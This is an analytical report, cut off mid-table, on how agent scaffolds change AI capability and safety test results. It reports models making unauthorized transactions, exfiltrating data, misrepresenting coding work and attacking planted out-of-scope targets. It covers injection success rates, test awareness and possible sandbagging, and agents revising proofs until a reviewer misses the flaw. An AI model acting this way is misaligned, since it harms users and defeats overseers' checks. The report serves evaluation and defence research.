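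OpenAI tested how much difference one such safeguard, a confirmation policy, makes. The policy is a set of instructions for when the agent should stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase, and users of OpenAI's products get it by default. OpenAI ran its models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The task instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, so mistakes were easy to make, but every task had a safe way to finish.

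| | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Without the policy, Sol made unauthorized transactions about five times as often. An API customer who writes its own instructions and omits such a policy may see a rate closer to the higher one. Astra's behavior depends much less on the policy, which suggests that better training can protect customers who write careless scaffolds. But not everyone uses the newest model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which is related to Sol, went from 7.2% misaligned outcomes to 19.7% without the policy. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke misaligned behavior, so the rates in ordinary offices should be lower.

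OpenAI also ran its deception tests without the standard prompt that all its products include, which is intended to discourage the model from misleading users. This brought the tests closer to what an outside builder would get. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra.

At least one new safeguard still applies when customers build their own scaffolds. According to the Astra card, OpenAI monitors all tool-using requests in the model's external deployment for misalignment. This goes further than its November post, where OpenAI claimed to monitor most external deployments of its frontier models.

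A model without its production filters may still refuse a dangerous request because of its training. Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Dangerous capabilities: positive and negative results

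A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a better scaffold used elsewhere could overturn a finding that the model lacks a capability, but not a finding that it has one.

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity because it found that the model had reached that level. A month earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said only that it could not rule that level out. Critical is the highest level in the framework, so no third-party scaffold could raise the classification. A scaffold could still make attacks cheaper or more reliable, which affects how strong the safeguards need to be.

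In several other classifications, the developer judged that a model fell below a threshold, so the result depends on the quality of the tests. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 can help with known chemical and biological weapons but doesn't meet the company's threshold for novel ones. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level.

The biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how a scaffold can complicate a negative result. Teams worked with the model for 16 hours on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Anthropic reports in the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that 27 of the 32 participants thought they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4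 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The teams also had "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributes to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's ability. The teams might therefore have produced better reports with software that worked better. But Anthropic also found that the model often cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations, and fixing the tools is unlikely to correct these errors of judgment. Anthropic's negative conclusion looks plausible, but repeating the exercise with the tool problems fixed would make it more convincing.

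For AI research, OpenAI gave the GPT-6.2 models five kinds of task:

- finding out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and compute
- training a model on competition data and ranking it against reference solutions

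Scaffolds probably matter more for the last three, where an agent benefits from running many experiments and tracking the results. A customer can also spend more than the fixed budget. This creates some doubt about Sol, which missed the High level even though it scored very close to Astra on OpenAI's general capabilities index, as thezvi points out.

Anthropic partly avoids the problem by also looking at its own research. It reports that its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. These measures reflect whatever scaffolds its staff use, including ones unavailable to outsiders. thezvi doubts that Anthropic can still be confident of this, because METR has since estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as 3 times, for a later internal model.

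Test security also makes tests less realistic. The isolated environments and limits on network and tool access that OpenAI introduced in August are clearly justified, but they make test conditions less like those of an agent with a live mailbox and an open internet connection. Testers can recover some of the realism with simulated networks.

In one such cyber test, OpenAI took very hard problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and planted extra targets in the software around the test, where a well-behaved model shouldn't look. With no cyber safeguards running, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it legitimately solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI stresses that the test had only two planted targets, so this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

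### Prompt injection

OpenAI's internal injection tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in third-party content such as web pages or messages. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, while its predecessor resisted 96.23%. OpenAI also retired two older tests, one on connectors and one on search and function calling, because recent models nearly always pass them.

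Small failure rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeded 0.21% of the time, an attacker would have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰) of at least one success in 100 attempts. At the older model's rate, the chance would be about 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, and most strangers who write to a furniture importer are less skilled attackers than GPT-Red, so this calculation only shows why the number of attempts matters.

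Another limitation of GPT-Red as a test is that OpenAI also uses it to train the model to resist attacks. The company Gray Swan provided a more independent check with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, covering coding, computer use and tool use. With Astra's safeguards on, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against it in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can make 15 attempts, for example by sending 15 emails, still has a realistic chance of success.

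Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its card. But it also reports that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

The next table lists the main tests and the questions they leave unanswered. "Not done" means the test's setup excludes the item, and "not reported" means the developer doesn't give that detail alongside the result.

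| Test | Setup | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: simulated deployment of GPT-6 Astra | Codex; more than 54,000 internal tasks | Not done: customers' tasks and scaffolds |
| OpenAI: respect for blocked commands | Auto-review in Codex | Not done: other builders' approval systems |
| OpenAI: workplace mistakes | Email, browser and other office software; with and without the confirmation policy | Not reported: the scaffold |
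| OpenAI: planted targets in ExploitGym | Very hard problems; no cyber safeguards | Not reported: the token budget |
| OpenAI: injection by GPT-Red | Automated attacks in third-party content | Not reported: the scaffold, tools and memory |
| OpenAI: injection by Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks; up to 15 attempts; safeguards on | Not reported: the scaffold and memory |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent | Claude Code and computer use; production safeguards off | Not done: other companies' coding agents |
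| thezvi, quoting Anthropic: biology with Claude Mythos 5.2 | Teams of people; 16 hours | Not done: longer projects |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may test quite differently. For customers, the most important gap is that the injection tests don't cover memory. A single-session test can't measure what happens after a hostile instruction gets into the importer's saved notes.

The table lists no safety margin to allow for later scaffolds. The margin Anthropic mentions for Opus 5.5 is instead a temporarily wider setting on the filters that guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

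### What outside evaluators add

Developers also invite outsiders to test their models before release. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research both evaluated the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among that model's outside testers.

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists three possible functions for such assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

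In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's work. They may repeat a test, review its method or examine the reasoning from the results to a conclusion about safety. Repeating a test with the same scaffold can expose a scoring error, but if the scaffold is too weak, the second result will also be too low. A review of the method could catch this if the reviewers ask what other scaffolds the developer tried. Exact replication may also be impossible when it requires technical infrastructure that the developer can't safely share.

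*Robustness* means testing the same safety claim with a different method chosen by the assessor. Third-party scaffolds are most useful here, because evaluators who bring their own can discover that a result depended on the developer's scaffold. Different methods sometimes disagree. In biology, thezvi reads OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra as showing very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. The scaffolds may not explain this disagreement, since the tasks could also differ, and thezvi suspects that the model recognized some tests and held back.

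*Supplementation* adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a developer could hire a team that knows open-source agents well to build a test around the most popular ones. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't propose this, and it warns that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models.

Outside testers don't always test the model that customers get. Anthropic gave METR an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing the stronger version is a cautious way to measure capability, but the results may be less informative about how the released model behaves.

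Outside tests also continue after release. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, tested the models with cyber safeguards disabled against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the median run took about 15 hours and cost about $168. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold out much longer.

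Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error made the test easier than AISI intended, giving the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though no login credentials. But the models had no internet connection, which an attacker's agent would have. AISI describes the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities, so even specialist evaluators with a large budget don't claim to have found the limit.

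### Can one strong scaffold stand for the rest?

Developers have a good argument against testing OpenClaw. They know their models better than anyone, employ skilled engineers and can afford a lot of computation, so their own scaffold should get more out of a model than a public one would. By this argument, testing weaker scaffolds would cost money and reveal nothing new.

For capability, this argument holds if the model does at least as well on a dangerous task with the developer's in-house scaffold as with any other scaffold an attacker could obtain, on a budget the attacker could afford. The risk depends on the model's highest success rate across all those scaffolds, but the developer has measured only the rate with its own. The condition may be met in programming but not in biology, where Anthropic's teams had trouble with their tools. A developer could check by running a few leading public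 scaffolds on the same tasks and publishing the scores.

The argument doesn't hold for conduct, because the scaffold that brings out a model's best performance won't necessarily bring out its worst behavior. The developer's own product may well be the safest place to run the model, since it includes a confirmation policy and a second model that reviews commands. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes more than doubled when OpenAI removed only the confirmation policy. Good behavior that comes from training should carry over to other scaffolds to some extent, but thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in a customer's scaffold.

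The strength of the developer's scaffold mostly doesn't affect exposure. An injection test can estimate how often a hostile instruction works once the model has read it, but not how many strangers can put text in front of the importer's assistant or what the assistant could send them in return. Developers could still test a few common arrangements, such as a public agent with a mailbox, saved notes and a timer.

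## Experiments on how much a scaffold adds to capability

A scaffold can raise a model's success rate without changing the model, most simply by catching mistakes before they spoil the rest of the task. Suppose the furniture importer's assistant must complete a customs declaration in 20 steps, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. One wrong step ruins the declaration, so the assistant succeeds in about 36% of cases (0.95²⁰). If the scaffold detects every failed step and lets the model retry it once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The assistant then completes about 95% of declarations (0.9975²⁰). This takes an average of one extra attempt per declaration, plus the work of checking each step.

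This calculation assumes that failures are independent and detection is perfect. If the scaffold detects only half the failures, the success rate is 59%. If it detects all of them but the second attempt works only half the time, because the model tends to repeat its mistake, the rate is 60%. With both problems, it is 47%, not far above the starting rate.

Failures may also cluster by task. In the extreme case, the model gets every step right in 95% of declarations and every step wrong in the rest. It still gets 95% of steps right, but it now completes 95% of declarations without any help, and retries add nothing. Retries also can't undo some mistakes, such as when the assistant mails a price list to the wrong customer.

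Both assumptions fail in real systems. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle solver that makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle, using models from three companies. On one puzzle, all 29 attempts failed. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with detection in a Google system where some agents review the proofs of others. When an agent can't repair a flawed argument, it occasionally keeps revising until the reviewer can no longer find the error. In other cases the agents never agree, and the proof gets worse with each round.

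### Early estimates of gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much such additions improve a model. It is a review, not an experiment, and covers techniques applied after a model's initial training, including tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding and ways of choosing among several answers. For each technique, it estimates how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The paper also warns that these techniques would be hard to govern because a wide range of actors could use them to enhance frontier models.

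Since then, researchers have run the same models in different scaffolds on the same tasks. The differences in score range from nothing measurable to tens of percentage points.

### Large gains on puzzles and mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds and published the results in September 2026 as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives the score and the cost of the whole run at four of the six reasoning settings.

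| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the scores differ by 36 to 81 points, and the higher-scoring run always costs less.

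OpenAI had already explained much of this gap in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to figure out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra, on games that are not public, support the same conclusion.

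Readers can easily credit the model with the scaffold's contribution. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a popular comparison, which TNW had itself published, between scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so about 37 of the 92 percentage points between the two figures came from changing the scaffold.

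The stronger scaffold behind Astra's result used OpenAI's own features, which the company recommends to all API customers, so a release test in OpenAI's usual setup would probably already include most of the gain. The result therefore doesn't show an outsider getting more out of a model than its developer could. Outside evaluators with a generic scaffold are the most likely to underestimate the model.

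Land's solver is a better example of what an outsider can add. Land, an independent researcher, built it over several months in the fall of 2025 for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark. Each task in that benchmark requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce candidate answers by reading the grids as text, looking at pictures of them or writing programs. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then compare all the reasoning and choose two answers, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

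ARC Prize announced in February 2026 that Land's system had scored 72.9% on non-public puzzles, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9% at $1.90, and Opus 4.5 alone 37.6% at $2.40. The system therefore scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 for about 20 times the cost. The comparison doesn't hold the model fixed, although GPT-5.2 supplies 21 of the system's 29 candidates and all of its judges.

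Land's leaderboard table has no score for Gemini 3 Pro by itself. The model's 54.0% entry, at $30.57 per puzzle, used a refinement scaffold from Poetiq, another outside builder. Google's Deep Think version of Gemini 3 scored lower, at 45.1%, and cost more than twice as much, at $77.16 per puzzle.

Before release, a developer normally tests its own model, but a customer can buy access to three rival models and have one check the work of the others. No company's model-level review would find the combined result unless the company deliberately tested such mixtures. Land expects the combination's advantage over the best single model to shrink as models improve, and reports that newer models had already narrowed it at a fraction of the cost.

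Google's AI co-mathematician gained more in relative terms. In May 2026 Zheng and colleagues reported that it had solved 23 of 48 research-level mathematics problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, had scored 19%. The system splits a problem into parallel lines of work, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and sends drafts to reviewer agents. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself so that the system's developers never saw them.

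The two scores come from quite different conditions. Epoch AI's standard scaffold provides a Python interpreter and sets a hard token limit. The co-mathematician had its own tools, could call Gemini Deep Think, and had up to 48 hours per problem with no token limit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably cost more to run than earlier systems, but give no figure. They describe it as a scaffold for standard commercial models that needs no special training, so an outside company with enough money could presumably build something similar.

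### Comparisons that found little or nothing

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. It mostly uses two general scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. Triframe prompts for advice before each action, generates several options and carries out the one its raters prefer. Skeptics suspected that these scaffolds understated what models could do in commercial coding agents, which Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into.

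METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether AI developers' own coding products outperform two other scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. It then resampled the results many times (a bootstrap) and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

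METR tried to rule out the possibility that its test had missed a real difference. It read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial agents did much worse and corrected scoring faults. It also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. Earlier experiments with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either.

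The products might still do better in practice. METR describes its connections to them as unpolished, and thinks the specialized GPT-5-Codex model might use Codex better than GPT-5 does. The products are also designed for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the real improvement in this period came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses it because it never tests models in them. The second claim is wrong, given METR's experiments. The first could still be true for a programmer who corrects the agent every few minutes. It is less relevant to the furniture importer, whose assistant runs at three in the morning with nobody there to correct it.

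*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found similarly small effects with public scaffolds. It tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 642 programming tasks using three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent offers a single command-line tool, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, and the scaffold explained 0.3%.

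Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. A scaffold that halves the cost of each solved task could matter to an attacker on a small budget, even if it doesn't help the model solve any new tasks.

These scores leave little room for improvement, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold. Results on the 51 hardest tasks are more informative. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them depending on the scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, but Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. That is a gap of 22 percentage points, though on a small set of tasks.

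A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran Opus 4.5 on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research from its code and data. The model scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. So it solved six tasks in each scaffold that it failed in the other, and 38 of the 39 (97%) in at least one. Some of this difference is probably luck, because a second run in the same scaffold would also have turned out differently. But an attacker who can recognize a success can use it regardless of which scaffold or run produced it.

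### Which models gain most

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) contains some evidence that better models depend less on their scaffolds, in which case the problem could gradually go away. On SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. However, the second range combines two models, and high scores have less room to vary.

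*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds each on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points between scaffolds, excluding runs affected by a software fault, or by 14 points if those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 4 to 6 points, depending on the difficulty level. Contrary to the preregistered prediction, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks.

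The two structured scaffolds separated planning from action. They made fewer tool calls than the simple ReAct loop but recovered from errors more often on the harder tasks, which fits the retry calculation. Starace also notes that the ReAct scaffold had a different web tool, so better tools may explain part of the 28 points. An outside builder usually changes the tools along with the loop, so the combined effect is still informative.

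Models sometimes score clearly higher with their developer's own scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified when it moved from the public SWE-agent to the scaffold of its developer, xAI. It also lists a 9.5-point difference for Opus 4.5 between two scaffolds, one of them Claude Code. Smaller experiments are hard to interpret. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one model's score on customer-service tasks differed by 26.7 points between scaffolds, or four tasks out of 15.

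### A model ten points below a warning level

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a set of hacking tasks and treats a score of 50% as a warning level. The model scores 40% in the developer's scaffold. The next table adds the score differences from the experiments above to that 40%.

| Comparison | Difference | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in commercial agents | None detected | 40% |
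| Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 | 1.7 points | 41.7% |
| Dan and colleagues, Inkling | 7.5 points | 47.5% |
| Land, compared with GPT-5.2 alone | 20 points | 60% |
| Starace, Opus 4.7 on harder tasks | 28 points | 68% |
| Zheng and colleagues, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 points | 69% |
| ARC Prize, Astra at maximum effort | 36 points | 76% |

Adding points like this is crude, because METR measured task lengths rather than percentages, and there's no particular reason to expect the same gain from every starting score. Multiplying would be worse, because the co-mathematician scored about 2.5 times as high as its base model, and applying that ratio would turn 40% into 101%.

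Still, the table shows why it is hard for the developer to choose a margin. Ten points is enough if the null results apply, but far too little if the large ones do. To cover the largest difference in the table, the developer would have to treat every model above 14% as a possible danger. That would be cautious, but it might flag so many models that the warning was no longer useful.

The right margin depends partly on how the developer got the 40%. If its scaffold already keeps the model's reasoning, checks intermediate results and allows a large budget, outsiders have fewer easy improvements left. If the 40% came from a bare loop with a tight token limit, the developer should expect a good outside scaffold to do much better. OpenAI's lower-bound principle allows for later gains, but a developer must estimate their size to set a margin.

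It could get one by running the same hacking tasks in several outside scaffolds. A spread of two points between the scores would make the 40% fairly reassuring, while a spread of 20 would be a good reason to apply the stronger safeguards now. Adding more tasks in the original scaffold is a poor substitute. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how consistently agent benchmarks rank models. It found that where few scaffolds had been tried, adding any number of similar tasks would raise the ranking's reliability by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

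### Why puzzle and mathematics gains don't transfer directly

The percentages in the table don't all measure the same thing. An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so 99.9% isn't the share of games it finished. ARC-AGI-2 allows two guesses per puzzle, while a warning level for hacking might refer to the share of attacks that succeed on the first attempt.

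A scaffold change may also help one agent but not another because only the first had the problem that the change fixes. Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold stopped discarding its reasoning. A coding agent that already keeps its reasoning can't gain from the same change, which may be one reason METR found so little difference.

Feedback is probably the most important difference. ARC Prize describes its games as deterministic and closed-ended, and a failed move does little harm. In a laboratory, a failure may take days to show up and could have several causes, so the scaffold is less likely to detect it, and retries are expensive. An intruder in a company network often learns at once whether an exploit worked, but a failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the attack. Scaffolds will therefore probably add more to hacking than to hands-on laboratory work.

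Hardy and colleagues measured how closely different scaffolds agreed in ranking the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the effect of scaffolds varies this much among ordinary tests of programming, browsing and customer service, neither Astra's 36 points nor METR's null result is a reliable guide to the effect of scaffolds on tests of biological or cyber capability.

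Some direct evidence comes from cybersecurity, where AISI found that larger computing budgets raise success on tasks. It concluded that accurate estimates probably require much larger budgets than testers commonly assume. AISI couldn't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and it cautions that the finding may not hold in other fields. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, a study of seven benchmarks found that more compute raised success rates by up to 25 percent, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software development.

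AISI, the EU AI Office and Australian testers varied the scaffolds around two open models on two hacking benchmarks for *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). They changed the agents' prompts and removed tools to see how success rates changed.

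## Experiments on whether safe behavior survives a change of scaffold

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, to avoid prejudice and to disagree with users who are wrong. A model might behave this way in any software that calls it, or only in conditions that resemble its training. Researchers can test this by giving the same model the same questions in several scaffolds.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safe behavior survives a change of scaffold in six models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The first version appeared in March 2026. The October version corrects several of its results and analyzes 60,112 answers.

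### Four ways to ask the same question

In direct use, the model gets the question and some standard instructions in a single API call. Gringras compared this with three simple scaffolds:

- ReAct, the loop of acting and looking at the result, ran for up to five rounds. The model had a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search that covered only the question itself. It used a tool in about a quarter of the runs.
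- In the multi-agent scaffold, the model answers and a second call asks the same model to act as a critic. The critic looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model may then revise its answer once.
- In map-reduce, the model first splits the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original. A final call gets the original question and the workers' answers, and combines them.

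The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA (817) tests whether a model gives true answers. A set of 500 sycophancy questions tests whether the model adopts an opinion because the user holds it. The fourth benchmark has 500 items from XSTest and OR-Bench, made up of 125 requests that the model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should answer. The first three benchmarks are multiple choice, and an AI judge scored the fourth.

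"Safe" therefore has a broad meaning here. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA counts as a safety failure, and so does refusing a harmless request.

On average, models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time in direct use, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% in map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points was too small to affect a deployment decision, and both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

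These averages depend on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA by 19.3 points but raised them by 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench, mainly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. Gringras would have found a smaller average loss with more questions that test whether models refuse harmless requests.

The small average for the multi-agent scaffold also hides large changes. On BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, the scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. When the passage didn't contain the answer, accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%. TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.1 points. A critic told to look for bias seems able to lead a model to drop a correct answer. Gringras could confirm that the effect was smaller than 2 points in only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark.

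A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the wording of the review instructions. Aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22 points (Mistral Large 2). The mildest wording never changed accuracy by more than 4 points. This suggests that, for the furniture importer, a line such as "double-check every answer for unfairness" could matter more than whether its framework makes one call or four.

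### The missing answer options

Much of the map-reduce loss occurs because the scaffold can separate a question from its answer options. For example, a passage might say that a nurse and a builder both missed a train, then ask which of them is careless. The options are the nurse, the builder and "not enough information". In direct use, the model receives all three options and will usually pick the third. In map-reduce, a worker may receive only the sub-question "Which of the two is more careless?" and guess. The final call receives all three options, but it also receives the worker's confident guess.

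Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to see what happened to the answer options. Half of the original prompts contained option markers such as "(A)", but the markers appeared in none of the first worker's 150 prompts, 3 of the second worker's 148 and 5 of the third worker's 125.

Gringras then reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with the options added to every worker's prompt. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe.

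| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Restoring the options clearly helped Opus, DeepSeek and Mistral. The estimate for GPT-5.2 is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%), and Llama 4 didn't benefit. The unrecovered part of the loss can't be attributed to damage to the models' values, because the new prompts both restored the options and told the workers to consider them. The March version divided the loss into a measurement problem and "genuine alignment effects", but Gringras withdrew that division in October because the experiment can't support it.

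A small test of public software supports the same conclusion. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has a map-reduce arrangement in which the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, it lowered accuracy by 4 points, while Gringras's own version lowered it by 28. This suggests that safety depends on whether the scaffold passes on the information the model needs, rather than on the use of map-reduce itself.

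Customers rarely give their agents multiple-choice questions, so this exact failure won't often occur in practice. But a scaffold can also drop instructions when it splits up a task. If the importer's instructions include "never tell customers what we pay our suppliers", and the framework gives a worker only the sub-task "answer the question about order 4417", the worker doesn't receive the rule and so can't follow it. Gringras didn't observe this, because the workers in the experiment received the benchmark's general instructions. Gringras still recommends that auditors check how many safety instructions reach each call.

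Question format can change how sycophantic a model appears, even without a scaffold. Gringras asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. An AI judge graded the open-ended answers, which may explain part of the difference between formats. Still, if a developer publishes only a multiple-choice score, customers don't learn much about how an assistant will behave when it writes emails.

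### Two models that moved in opposite directions

The next table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with direct use. The last column covers only the sycophancy questions, where a gain means the model agreed with the user less often.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
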